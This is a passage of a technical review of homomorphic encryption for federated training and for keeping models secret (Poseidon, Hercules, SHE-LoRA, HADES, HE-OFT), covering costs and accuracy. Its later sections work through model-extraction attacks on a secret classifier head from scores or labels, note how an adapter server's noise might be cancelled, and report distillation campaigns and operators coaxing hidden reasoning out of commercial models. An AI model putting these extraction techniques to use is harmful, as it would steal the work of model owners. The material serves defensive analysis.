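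Training fewer weights saves much more. The adapter in that system consists of two narrow matrices for each large one in the original model. For a large matrix with $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, an adapter of rank $r$ reduces the number of weights to train from $d_{\text{out}} d_{\text{in}}$ to $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4%. At the same ratio, a model with seven billion weights would need an adapter with about 27 million. The encrypted update would shrink from 760 GB to about 3 GB, which organisations with good connections could exchange every round.

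### Where the time goes in encrypted training

In encrypted aggregation, the server does roughly one multiplication and one addition per ciphertext from each client. In encrypted training, every client has to run every example forwards and backwards through the network under encryption.

The formulas that Sav and colleagues give for Poseidon make it possible to count the operations. Take a layer in the middle of a network whose layers all have 64 neurons, with a polynomial of degree three as its activation function. For one example, the layer needs:

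- 12 rotations in the forward pass, six to add up the products and six to copy the results into position for the next layer;
- 12 more rotations in the backward pass;
- three products of two ciphertexts, one forwards and two backwards;
- about four more such products to calculate the activation function and its slope.

Each ciphertext product includes a relinearisation, which takes about as much computation as a rotation because both are forms of key switching. Additions hardly affect the total.

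The ciphertexts also need refreshing. A training step for a three-layer network uses up to 27 levels and a fresh ciphertext provides six, so each step takes four or five refreshes. According to Xu and colleagues, refreshing takes a fairly small part of the total time when the parties do it together, while rotations and products take most of it.

A server that trains alone has to use conventional bootstrapping, which takes far more computation. Sav and colleagues compared Poseidon with an earlier single-server system by Nandakumar and colleagues, using a small network and a batch of 60 examples. The earlier system took 2,400 seconds on 30 threads, while Poseidon took about one second with ten parties. Poseidon also used stronger encryption, with 128-bit instead of 80-bit security. The ten parties' extra computers explain only a small part of the difference in time.

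### Training times for Poseidon and Hercules

Poseidon showed in 2020 that encrypted training of a neural network could finish within hours, and Hercules reduced the times in 2022. The table gives two sets of times for Poseidon because Xu and colleagues also ran it on their own machines, which had 18 processor cores each instead of 12.

| Data | Parties | Network | Rounds | Poseidon, original | Poseidon, rerun | Hercules |
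|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default, 30,000 records | 10 | 2 dense layers | 500 | 8.7 min | 2.7 min | 1 min |
| Handwritten digits, 60,000 images | 10 | 3 dense layers | 1,000 | 1.4 h | 1.2 h | 26 min |
| CIFAR-10, 60,000 photographs | 50 | 2 convolutional, 2 pooling, 2 dense layers | 25,000 | 175 h | 126 h | 41 h |
| CIFAR-100, 60,000 photographs | 50 | 6 convolutional, 2 pooling, 2 dense layers | 54,000 | 1,404 h | 363 h | 127 h |

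(In a dense layer, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights to each part of an image.)

The original times for 50 parties, including the 58 days for the CIFAR-100 network, are extrapolations. Sav and colleagues measured the time for one round and multiplied it by the number of rounds.

On the same machines, Hercules was about three times as fast as Poseidon. Comparing its CIFAR-100 time with Poseidon's original figure would make it look eleven times as fast. Much of the improvement comes from how Hercules multiplies matrices. By Xu and colleagues' count, multiplying two 64-by-64 matrices takes 232 rotations in Hercules and 768 in Poseidon.

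Hercules reduced the traffic even more. To train the digits network, each party exchanged 17.6 GB with Hercules and 703 GB with Poseidon, whose packing method stores many copies of the same numbers. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 8.2 TB and 247 TB.

The 1.4 hours for the digits network cover very little training. Each round used ten examples from each of ten parties, so 1,000 rounds used 100,000 examples, fewer than two passes through the data. The network has about 55,000 weights, and ordinary training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each example. That makes about 33 billion operations, which a laptop can do in a few seconds. When Sav and colleagues trained a network twice as wide for 15 passes, with three parties, it took 73 hours. (Systems that split the data among three servers by secret sharing did the same job in about an hour or less.)

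### More parties, wider layers and deeper networks

Sav and colleagues tested between 3 and 24 parties with 200 examples each, and the running time hardly changed because the parties process their own data in parallel. Training gets faster when a fixed amount of data is divided among more parties. The digits network took less than an hour to train with 20 parties instead of 10. Total traffic grows in proportion to the number of parties because all of them take part in every refresh.

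Distance may matter more than the number of parties. The tests used a simulated network with a delay of 0.17 milliseconds, which is realistic for machines in one building. Hospitals on different continents might wait 100 milliseconds for each exchange of messages. With four or five refreshes per example and ten examples per party in each round, 1,000 rounds need about 45,000 refreshes. If the parties did them one after another, the waiting alone would add more than an hour to the 1.4 hours. Refreshing many ciphertexts in the same exchange would reduce this.

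Wider layers need few extra rotations in Poseidon, but only while the weights fit into one ciphertext. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 64 neurons has 65,536 weights, which fill 16 ciphertexts with 4,096 slots each, and the parties must process all 16. They can do so in parallel if they have enough processor cores, but the total work still grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

Computation grows in proportion to the number of layers, if the added layers are similar to the existing ones, because each needs its own rotations, products and levels. Deeper networks for harder problems also tend to need more rounds, which can add more computation than the extra layers do. In Hercules, one round took about 1.5 seconds for the digits network and 8.4 seconds for the CIFAR-100 network, or between five and six times as long, but the CIFAR-100 network needed 54 times as many rounds.

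### GPUs and dedicated chips

Graphics processors (GPUs) suit HE well because the same operation applies to thousands of coefficients at once. Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, measured the speedup for a whole training run, in which one machine trains a network to recognise handwritten digits under encryption. The machine gets no help from the key's holder, so it has to use conventional bootstrapping. A hundred weight updates took 14,268 seconds on an ordinary processor and 293 seconds on a GPU, which was about 49 times as fast and gave identical results.

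A longer run made ten passes over 4,800 images in 49 minutes. The network reached 90.35% accuracy, compared with 90.41% for the same training without encryption. The run made 1,000 updates, each taking about three seconds. Hercules needed about 1.5 seconds per round for its own digits network, using ten servers that refreshed ciphertexts together. The networks and batches differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but a GPU can apparently make up for much of the extra time that bootstrapping takes without help from other servers.

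Mihara obtained this speed-up by keeping both the training arithmetic and the bootstrapping on the GPU. Accelerating only some of the operations would help much less. If ciphertext products and rotations take 80% of the time and a chip does them 100 times faster, the whole run becomes only about five times faster, because the other 20% takes as long as before. Claims about a new chip's speed at single operations are therefore weak evidence of how fast it would train a model, since training also needs transposed matrices, sums over batches, weight updates and many refreshes.

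Network speed also limits federated training. Each party in Hercules exchanges 8.2 terabytes to train the CIFAR-100 model, which takes about 18 hours at one gigabit per second, the speed that Sav and colleagues simulated. Faster processors couldn't bring the total training time below that without a change to the protocol. A party could avoid the exchanges by doing its own bootstrapping, but it would then need much more computing power.

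Speed comparisons are also misleading if the encryption settings differ in security, since a smaller $N$ makes every operation faster. Mihara found that the published settings of ReBoot, an earlier system for encrypted training, are below the usual security threshold, and so doesn't claim to outperform ReBoot outright. Sav and colleagues made a similar complaint about several older systems.

Much of the recent work on hardware is about running trained networks. *Cerium* (2025), for example, spreads encrypted inference across several GPUs. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) also concentrates on inference, and describes the encrypted training of deep networks as largely unexplored. Its best result is about eight seconds per image when many images are processed together. At that speed, one forward pass over the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set would take more than four and a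 half days, not including the time to calculate gradients. Federated clients would have a somewhat easier task, because they can read their own images and need to encrypt only the weights.

### The largest model so far

The CIFAR-100 network in Hercules appears to be the largest network with a published time for training all its weights under encryption. It reached 43.4% accuracy, and its layer sizes suggest it has fewer than 200,000 weights. ResNet-50, which is small by current standards, has more than 100 times as many, and Llama 2 has more than 30,000 times as many.

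Frery and colleagues wrote in 2025 that fully encrypted training needed too much computation for large language models. A 49-fold speed-up is not enough to make it practical. Each client would also need to hold about 760 GB of encrypted weights for a model with seven billion weights, plus encrypted gradients and intermediate results. Banks could train a small credit-risk model in minutes without any of them being able to read it. A firm that wants clients to improve a large language model has to leave most of the weights readable or find another way to hide them.

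## Is it enough to encrypt only part of the model?

Encrypting only part of a model keeps the overhead manageable, even for a large language model. But it prevents theft only if clients never get the key to the encrypted part and can do little with the unencrypted part alone. Designs that encrypt a fraction of each update usually give every client the key, because they are a lower-overhead form of encrypted aggregation. Other designs keep a fraction of the model encrypted from everyone, and how well they prevent theft depends on how good a model a client could build from the unencrypted part.

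### Encrypting the most sensitive part of each update

In selective encryption, a client encrypts only the weights that would reveal most about its data and sends the rest of its update unencrypted. Jin and colleagues' FedML-HE can work this way. *SHE-LoRA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to language models that clients fine-tune with adapters. An adapter has two narrow matrices, $B$ and $A$, and the client adds their product $BA$ to a large public matrix. SHE-LoRA encrypts some columns of $A$, which acts directly on the client's data and so reveals more about it than $B$ does.

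Each client first works out which columns matter most. The exact test would be to set a column to zero and measure how much the model's error rises, but that takes too long for a large model. Liu and colleagues instead estimate the importance of column $j$ as

$$S_j = \lVert X_j \rVert \sum_i |A_{ij}|,$$

where $\lVert X_j \rVert$ is the overall size of the $j$-th input feature in the client's data. A column with weights 0.2 and −0.3 and an input of size 4 scores 0.5 × 4 = 2.0. A column with larger weights, 0.6 and 0.5, but an input of size 1 scores only 1.1, so the client would give it lower priority.

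The clients encrypt whole columns because every number in column $j$ of $BA$ depends on all of column $j$ of $A$, so a single encrypted weight would make the whole column of the product unreadable anyway. The ciphertext grows if clients choose different columns, because the server's total is unreadable wherever any client encrypted. The clients therefore send the server their preferred columns and scores under order-preserving encryption, which hides numbers but keeps their order. The server uses these to draw up a common list, and the clients move the listed columns to one side of the matrix, where they pack neatly into ciphertexts.

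In tests with 50 clients and a language model with three billion weights, clients encrypted only 0.125% to 0.5% of the columns, depending on how powerful their devices were. For a matrix with 3,200 columns, 0.125% is four columns. A later version of the work applied the method to a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Encrypting 0.125% of the parameters took 242 seconds and produced 386 MB of ciphertext per update, according to *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026).

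Liu and colleagues also report that SHE-LoRA cuts encryption time by up to 99.8% compared with MaskCrypt, an earlier selective method based on Paillier. Both methods encrypted the same share of the weights, so this figure doesn't measure the benefit of partial encryption. SHE-LoRA was faster because it packs many weights into each CKKS ciphertext.

None of this keeps the model from the clients, who all share one secret key. At the end of each round, the server sends back the merged columns, some readable and some encrypted. Each client decrypts its part and rebuilds a complete adapter for the next round. The server does cut the result down to each client's capacity, so a thief who joined with a powerful device would get a larger adapter than one who joined with a weak device.

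Selective encryption also weakens the protection against the server. In the test with three billion weights, the server could read all of $B$ and at least 99.5% of the columns of $A$. The missing columns are the ones whose loss would most harm the model's performance, so a stolen adapter might work badly at first. A server operator with suitable data could probably train replacements, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

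They did test an attack that reconstructs a client's training text from its update. On one set of film reviews, with eight examples per batch, encrypting a single column reduced the attack's score from 81 to zero, where higher scores mean the attacker recovered more of the text. With four examples per batch, the score fell only from 90 to 66. These results are evidence about data protection, not about whether a participant can steal the model.

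*FedShield-LLM* (Mia and Amini, 2025) reduces the overhead in another way. Clients remove the least important adapter weights before encrypting their updates. Mia and Amini used this method to fine-tune versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights. The server sends the updated model to the clients every round, so every client still ends up with a copy.

### HADES: an encrypted network beside a readable one

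*HADES* (Kaynak, Bayramoglu and Sav, 2026) keeps part of the model encrypted throughout training, under a split key that no client can use alone.

HADES divides the model according to its input features. It first applies principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the original features with new ones, each a mixture of the old. The new features come in order of how much they vary from one example to the next. The first few go into a network that the clients train under encryption, much as in Poseidon, and the others go into an ordinary readable network. Each network gives every possible answer a score, and HADES combines the two scores into

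$$\bar z = \alpha\, z_{\text{encrypted}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{readable}},$$

with $\alpha$ = 0.5 in the experiments.

Suppose the correct answer has a target score of 1, and the encrypted network gives it 0.4 and the readable one 0.8. The combined score is 0.6. The encrypted network learns from the combined error, 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so it learns to make up for the readable network's mistakes. The readable network learns only from its own error, 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, because the combined score is encrypted. It therefore becomes a complete classifier on its own, and every client has a copy.

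Kaynak and colleagues tested HADES on breast cancer records (569 patients with 30 features each), the MNIST handwritten digits (70,000 images with 784 features) and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers (99,289 images with 3,072 features). They also trained a single network on the encrypted features alone, to see what the combination adds.

| Encrypted features | MNIST, encrypted features alone | MNIST, both networks | SVHN, encrypted features alone | SVHN, both networks |
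|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.68% | 90.44% | 19.59% | 66.06% |
| 8 | 84.15% | 90.67% | 30.97% | 54.15% |
| 16 | 91.39% | 92.64% | 57.00% | 59.75% |
| 64 | 94.60% | 94.54% | 70.61% | 72.01% |
| 256 | 94.43% | 94.73% | 70.25% | 71.45% |

The first row suggests that much of the model's value can be in the part that clients can copy. The encrypted network had only one of each image's 784 features, which isn't enough to tell ten digits apart, and a network with only that feature was right 20.68% of the time. The combination reached 90.44%, so the readable network, which had the other 783 features, must have supplied nearly all of the accuracy. A client that copied only the readable network would probably have a model almost as good as the whole. This is an inference, because Kaynak and colleagues don't report the readable network's accuracy by itself.

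The SVHN results point the same way. As the number of encrypted features rose from one to eight, the encrypted features became more useful on their own, but the accuracy of the combination fell from 66% to 54%. The likely reason is that the readable network had lost seven of its best features. (The breast cancer records are uninformative here, since a single PCA feature captures 98% of their variation and is enough for about 95% accuracy.)

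A thief's gain is less clear when the clients encrypt 256 features. The encrypted network alone then performs about as well as the combination, so it is clearly valuable. But the readable network still has 528 features on MNIST, and nobody has measured how well it performs with them. A thief could also train a substitute for the encrypted network on its own records, because it knows all of their features. The quality of the substitute would depend on how much data the thief has.

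The accuracy tests simulated the encryption in ordinary software, and the comparison in the table also used exact activation functions instead of polynomials. In a separate simulation with polynomials, HADES reached 97.1% on the breast cancer records (16 features encrypted), 95.0% on MNIST (256) and 70.4% on SVHN (256). A single readable network trained on pooled data reached 94.7%, 95.0% and 63.1%. So dividing the model doesn't seem to harm accuracy, although the pair of networks had more weights than the single one.

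The security tests, like those for SHE-LoRA, measured data reconstruction, not model theft. An attacker tried to recover a client's image from the readable network's gradients. Kaynak and colleagues then scored the result's similarity to the original, with 1 meaning identical. With no encryption, the attacker recovered the images perfectly. With 16 encrypted features, the similarity was 0.48 on MNIST and 0.53 on SVHN, and with 256 it was 0.11 and 0.04. These results don't show how many features to encrypt against theft, because the features that reveal what an image looks like aren't necessarily the ones that make a stolen model useful.

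### The time that HADES saves

Encrypting fewer features shortens training only modestly. Kaynak and colleagues measured training time with real encryption on synthetic data with 32 features. Encrypting fewer features cut the time by up to 28% compared with encrypting all 32, but deeper networks reduced the saving to about 7% in the worst case. An operation on a ciphertext takes the same time however many of its slots hold useful numbers. Each extra encrypted layer also adds four rotations and three ciphertext products to every training step, whatever the number of input features.

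The larger savings come from using the free slots for more examples. Ten clients trained for ten passes through the data, with these results:

| Data | Encrypted features | Examples per client in each step | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 (all) | 1 | 203 s |
| Breast cancer | 2 | 16 | 12.5 s |
| MNIST | 256 | 1 | 4.3 h |
| MNIST | 64 | 1 | 3.3 h |
| MNIST | 64 | 4 | 1.0 h |
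| SVHN | 256 | 1 | 6.2 h |
| SVHN | 64 | 4 | 1.4 h |

On MNIST, reducing the number of encrypted features from 256 to 64 cut the time by about a quarter, and processing four examples at once then cut the remaining time by more than two thirds. Kaynak and colleagues ran at most 100 steps of each configuration, so the longer times appear to be extrapolations.

The times and accuracies also come from different networks. The MNIST and SVHN networks in the timing tests had no hidden layers, while those in the main accuracy test had one and two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The 4.3-hour training time on MNIST is therefore not for the network that reached 95.0% accuracy, which would take longer to train because it has a hidden layer. HADES is still very slow compared with ordinary training, which takes seconds for networks of this size.

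### Keeping only the fine-tuned part secret

Leaving part of a model readable costs its owner nothing if that part is a public model and only the fine-tuning is secret.

Zhang, Zheng and Bao (2025), in *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model*, describe a simple version with one owner and no federated training. The user runs the public model on their own machine, and the owner keeps the adapter on a server. Whenever the calculation reaches an adapter, the user encrypts the intermediate values and sends them to the server. The server multiplies them by the adapter's unencrypted weights, and the user decrypts the result and continues. The encryption protects the user's text, while the adapter is safe from direct copying because it never leaves the server. With ChatGLM2-6B, a model of about six billion weights, this took 1.61 seconds per token (a word or part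 of a word).

A user can work out the secret adapter because it only multiplies and adds, and the user sees both its input and its output. If the user submits a 1 followed by zeros, the answer is the first row of the adapter's matrix. A 1 in the second position gives the second row, and so on. Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this by adding noise and a secret offset to every answer, and they retrain the adapter to tolerate both. But the offset is the same for every query, so it seems a user could cancel it by subtracting one answer from another, then average out the noise over many queries.

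### HE-OFT's shared head

HE-OFT, which Kanpak and colleagues published in October 2026, lets several organisations fine-tune a public model together without any of them receiving the result. It keeps only the model's last layer secret. The rest of the public model, called the backbone, turns an input such as a news story into a list of 768 numbers, or features. The last layer, called the classifier head, turns these features into a score for each possible answer, or class. With four classes, the head has 3,076 weights, including one constant per class, while the backbone used for text, RoBERTa-base, has more than 100 million.

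Training takes four steps:

1. The clients generate a joint public key, and each keeps its own share of the secret key.
2. Each client trains a small adapter and a head on its own data, for 200 steps and without encryption. All the heads start from the same public weights.
3. Each client keeps its adapter. It encrypts the change in its head, along with the number of examples it has of each class, and uploads both once.
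4. The server merges the changes under encryption. The merged head stays encrypted for good.

When the server merges the heads, a client counts for more in the classes it knows well. If client $j$ has $n_{j,c}$ examples of class $c$ and changed that class's weights by $\Delta_{j,c}$, the merged weights are

$$\theta^*_c = \theta_{0,c} + \frac{\sum_j n_{j,c}\, \Delta_{j,c}}{\sum_j n_{j,c}},$$

where $\theta_{0,c}$ are the public starting weights. Suppose that client A has 30 sports stories and raised one of the weights for "sport" by 0.4, while client B has 10 and lowered it by 0.2. The merged change is (30 × 0.4 − 10 × 0.2) / 40 = 0.25. A client with no sports stories has no influence on these weights.

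The totals in the denominator also stay encrypted, because otherwise all but one of the clients could together work out the last client's counts by subtraction. The server must therefore use a polynomial approximation to divide by an encrypted number. With ten clients, this takes 4.2 seconds and happens once.

Encrypted aggregation fails to prevent model theft when clients need a readable copy of the merged model to start the next round. HE-OFT avoids this problem by using only one round. Each client knows the head it trained but never needs to read the merged one. A single round can work because all the clients start from the same pretrained backbone, which keeps their solutions close enough to average. Stopping after one round still loses some accuracy when the clients' data differ, since further rounds would correct the errors of the first merge.

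### Why the secret part comes last

Kanpak and colleagues put the secret part of the model after the last non-linear function, where only multiplication and addition remain, because HE handles these easily. A client that wants a prediction runs the backbone on its own machine, so everything the backbone needs has to be readable there. If the clients shared a secret adapter inside the backbone, its output would be encrypted, and the client would have to calculate every later non-linear function under encryption, including the softmax in each attention layer. Each function would need its own polynomial, and the encrypted values would need frequent refreshing.

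To get a prediction, the client calculates the 768 features, encrypts them and sends them to the server. The server multiplies them by the encrypted head to get an encrypted score for each class, then finds the highest score without decrypting any of them. Key switching, as in Poseidon, passes the result to the client. The client gets only the name of the highest-scoring class, called the label, because with the scores it could calculate the head exactly after 769 queries. Copying the head from labels alone is harder but still possible.

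Clients can use HE-OFT with the public backbone alone, or each client can add its own adapter. To choose between these arrangements, they prepare a shared head for each, test both under encryption on held-out examples, and decrypt only the name of the better one. A simple vote gave poor results because each client's adapter looks good on that client's own data. On average, this made the adapters seem 28 percentage points more accurate than they were across all classes. Kanpak and colleagues instead give a client's adapter no credit for classes that the client has never seen. This method made the right choice in 12 of 15 trials on the five main tasks.

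### HE-OFT's accuracy

Kanpak and colleagues tested HE-OFT with ten clients on four text tasks and one image task. They divided the data so unevenly that a few classes dominated each client's share. For the "disclosed model" in the table, the adapters are merged as well as the heads, and everybody receives the result.

| Task | Classes | One client alone | HE-OFT, public backbone | HE-OFT, own adapters | Disclosed model | Pooled data |
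|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 4 | 47.5% | 64.9% | 47.9% | 73.9% | 92.1% |
| TREC (types of question) | 6 | 40.0% | 60.7% | 42.9% | 71.1% | 96.7% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 14 | 45.1% | 78.9% | 75.4% | 92.5% | 98.8% |
| Banking77 (bank customers' requests) | 77 | 24.9% | 20.6% | 68.6% | 76.0% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 100 | 19.7% | 74.8% | 77.4% | 78.4% | 89.3% |

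With the arrangement that the clients selected, HE-OFT was 61 to 79% accurate, compared with 20 to 48% for a client alone. It kept 85 to 96% of the disclosed model's accuracy. On every task except DBpedia, keeping the model secret reduced accuracy less than training on divided data in a single round did. On TREC, for example, the disclosed model was 26 points less accurate than pooled training, and HE-OFT was 10 points less accurate than the disclosed model.

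The column for one client alone also shows roughly how well a client can do without the secret head, using the public backbone, its own adapter and a head trained on its own data. In these tests, the readable parts of HE-OFT made a much worse model than the whole. Kaynak and colleagues report no such figure for HADES.

The size of this gap depends heavily on how unevenly the data is divided among clients. In a test on CIFAR-10 with five clients, a client training alone reached 38% accuracy when the division was very uneven and 57% when it was less uneven, while HE-OFT reached 95% both times. A client whose own data covers all the classes well would have less reason to steal the head. The results also vary with chance differences in how the data is divided. On AG-News, the shared head with the public backbone was 81%, 74% and 40% accurate in three random divisions, and the division that gave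 40% left three of the ten clients with too few examples to train on.

Much of the accuracy comes from the backbone's earlier training. Hercules took 127 hours to train a CIFAR-100 network from scratch under encryption and reached 43.4% accuracy. HE-OFT reaches higher accuracy after a few seconds of merging because it encrypts only the last layer of a network already trained to interpret photographs.

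### The cost of each answer

HE-OFT moves most of the computation from training the model to using it. With ten clients, one prediction took between 7 and 29 minutes on a single processor core.

| | 4 classes | 14 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on one core | 443 s | 919 s | 1,713 s |
| Projected time with a GPU for refreshing | 56 s | 118 s | 255 s |
| Ciphertext refreshes | 19 | 39 | 69 |
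| Traffic | 13.5 MiB | 13.5 MiB | 13.5 MiB |

Finding the highest score takes 96 to 99% of the running time. Each comparison uses a polynomial approximation of the sign function, as in Hercules, and consumes many levels. The server runs the comparisons as a knockout tournament, which needs seven rounds for 100 classes instead of 99 consecutive comparisons. Returning the scores instead of the label would take only 2.6 seconds with four classes, but would make the head easy to copy.

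The GPU times are projections. Kanpak and colleagues measured one refresh at 2.28 seconds on a GPU, compared with about 23 seconds on a processor core, and assumed everything else stayed on the processor. Even at 56 seconds per answer, 10,000 predictions made one after another would take six and a half days. That speed might suit a hospital that needs a second opinion on a few difficult cases a day, but not a bank that has to check every card payment.

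The clients could speed up the computation by refreshing the ciphertexts together, as in Poseidon. Finding the highest of 100 scores would then take 113 seconds instead of 1,468, but each answer would need about 1.6 GiB of traffic. HE-OFT therefore has the server refresh the ciphertexts alone, using special keys. The clients generate these keys together once, which takes 8.7 GiB of traffic.

Preparation adds some one-off overhead. Each client sends 344 MiB to set up the other keys and 12 to 44 MiB for its encrypted heads. Choosing between the two arrangements took 400 seconds and 3.4 GiB with five clients and four classes. With 20 clients and 100 classes, it took about two hours and 145 GiB.

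In the version that Kanpak and colleagues tested, every client also has to be online for every answer, because they set the decryption threshold to require all the clients.

### What the secret head leaves unprotected

HE-OFT protects only the merged head, not the backbone that comes before it. This suits a consortium that starts from a public model and wants to prevent any member from taking the joint result. It doesn't help a firm that would have to use its own valuable model as the backbone, because every client needs an unencrypted copy of the backbone to train its head and request predictions.

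The clients also can't share improvements to the inside of the model without disclosing them. Each adapter helps only the client that trained it, which is one reason HE-OFT reached 79% on DBpedia while the disclosed model reached 93%. Adapters matter most when the public backbone doesn't separate the classes well. On Banking77, the shared head was 21% accurate with the bare backbone and 69% with the clients' own adapters. An intruder could steal those adapters from their owners' machines, where they are readable.

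Several clients can also build a rival model without attacking the encryption. Each client still has a readable copy of the head it trained, so nine of ten clients could merge their copies in ordinary software and lose only the tenth's contribution. Protecting the merged head therefore matters most when the client left out has something the others lack, such as the only examples of a class.

Kanpak and colleagues point out that the last layer of a language model, which scores every token in the vocabulary, could take the place of the classifier head, but they tested only classification. Generating text would require a separate query for every token, and each query would involve finding the highest of tens of thousands of scores instead of at most 100.

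## How can an encrypted model still be copied or exposed?

A participant with permission to use an encrypted model can copy it by querying it enough times, without decrypting any weights. A dishonest server can trick the clients into decrypting the weights, and decrypted results can leak the secret key. Participants may also deliberately expose the model by releasing an unencrypted copy for testing. Encryption also makes sabotage harder to detect because nobody can inspect the updates.

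### Copying a model from its scores

Linear models are the easiest to copy, and HE-OFT's secret classifier head is linear. For each class, it multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Suppose a head has two features and calculates the score for "fraud" as $0.7x_1 - 0.2x_2 + 0.1$. A client that doesn't know these three numbers can find them with three queries:

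| Query $(x_1, x_2)$ | Score | What the client learns |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.1 | The constant is 0.1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | The first weight is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 |
| (0, 1) | −0.1 | The second weight is −0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2 |

Each answer contains a score for every class, so the same three queries reveal the whole head, however many classes it has. With $d$ features, each class has $d+1$ unknown numbers, so the client needs $d+1$ queries. Realistic inputs work as well as zeros and ones, as long as they are varied enough for the equations to have only one solution. The owner therefore can't prevent the attack by rejecting strange inputs, which a server that receives only encrypted inputs couldn't recognise anyway.

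Kanpak and colleagues tested this on their own classification heads, which have 768 features. When the head returned probabilities instead of just a label, 769 answers were enough to build a copy that agreed with the original on nearly every test input. They also cite a 2024 attack on a commercial language model, whose last layer is also linear. The attackers recovered that layer for a few tens of dollars, using an interface that returned probabilities and let users adjust the scores. The operators then restricted the use of these two functions together.

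### Copying a model from its labels

To prevent this, HE-OFT returns only the label of the highest-scoring class. In the two-feature example, suppose the label is "fraud" whenever the score is above zero. A client can then search for the boundary where the label changes. With $x_2 = 0$, $x_1 = 0$ gives "fraud" and $x_1 = -1$ doesn't. The client tries the midpoint, −0.5, and keeps halving the interval that contains the boundary until it reaches about −0.143. With $x_1 = 0$, the same method finds a boundary at $x_2 = 0.5$. The line through these two points is $7x_1 - 2x_2 + 1 = 0$.

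Finding each boundary point to three digits of precision takes about ten queries, so the client needs about 20 queries instead of three. The client also can't tell whether the weights are 0.7 and −0.2 or 7 and −2, but this hardly matters to a thief because both versions give the same labels.

Kanpak and colleagues measured the attack using a simpler strategy, in which the attacker submits feature vectors, collects the labels and fits a linear model to them. They scored each copy by its fidelity, the share of test inputs on which it gives the same label as the original.

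| Task | Classes | Weights in the head | Queries for 90% fidelity | Fidelity of always guessing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 4 | 3,076 | 12,000 | 49% |
| DBpedia | 14 | 10,766 | 50,000 | 25% |
| Banking77 | 77 | 59,213 | 200,000 | 8% |

So labels made copying 16 to 260 times as expensive as scores did, but not impossible. In each case, 90% fidelity took between three and five queries per weight. For a head with $C$ classes and $d$ features, the results roughly fit

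$$Q \approx \frac{0.4\,C d}{1 - F},$$

where $Q$ is the number of queries and $F$ is the fidelity. Halving the copy's disagreement with the original therefore takes about twice as many queries.

A skilled attacker would need fewer queries. Published attacks locate the boundaries between classes precisely and solve for the weights, and each extra digit of precision then takes only a fixed number of additional queries. Kanpak and colleagues tested a crude version that uses half its queries to search for boundaries. It did worse than the simple strategy in 13 of 15 settings, but better on AG-News once the attacker had many queries for each weight. Their figures therefore show how many queries a straightforward attacker would need, and an owner who treats them as a safe minimum may allow too many.

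A copied head exposes the model but apparently reveals little about the training data. Kanpak and colleagues gave an attacker the readable heads for three text tasks and tested whether it could guess which records the clients had trained on. The attack scored between 0.49 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same attack scored 0.58 on Banking77 and 0.69 on CIFAR-100 when the full model was disclosed, including the clients' merged adapters.

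### Limiting the number of queries

The owner can limit how many questions each client may ask, but must set the limit low enough to account for clients pooling their answers. Kanpak and colleagues calculate that keeping nine colluding clients below 90% fidelity means limiting each to about 1,300 questions on AG-News and about 22,000 on Banking77, where the larger head is harder to copy. A client that asks 20 questions a day would reach the AG-News limit in a little over two months. Resetting the count would let the copying continue, unless the clients had also trained a substantially different head.

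HE-OFT's slowness itself limits copying. At 443 seconds per answer, one processor core would take two months to produce 12,000 answers. With the projected GPU times, producing them would take about eight days, so faster encryption would also make copying easier.

Adding noise to the answers works less well. Kanpak and colleagues had the server replace some labels at random. On AG-News, enough noise to reduce the copy's fidelity to 77% also reduced the accuracy of clients' answers to 37%, below the 49% they would have got by always naming the most common class. A thief can average out the errors over many queries, but an honest client who asks a single question can't.

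Other defences look for suspicious patterns in the queries, or demand extra computation from users whose queries look unusual. Neither works here, because the server can't read the queries. It can still limit the number of queries per client, since it sees which client is asking, but this only works if the server counts honestly. If any seven clients out of ten can decrypt together, a client can also spread its queries over different groups, so that no group sees them all.

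### Copying commercial models

Commercial language models already face copying on a large scale. Customers of Anthropic's Claude never see the model's weights, so they are in much the same position as a client that can only query an encrypted model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They allegedly used the exchanges for distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports a later accusation that an Alibaba laboratory used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges.

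Distillation produces a different network with some of the original model's abilities, which may be all that a competitor wants. It doesn't recover the original weights or require anyone to break encryption. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated the company's models into reproducing their hidden reasoning without breaking the company's encryption.

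The public evidence comes mainly from the AI providers and the US government. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that Moonshot denies using distillation to develop its models, and that nobody has published server logs or training data to support the latest allegations.

The February figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, well under the 1,300 that HE-OFT could allow each client on AG-News. A limit per account therefore protects little if one customer can open thousands of accounts, though it suits a federation of ten known hospitals much better.

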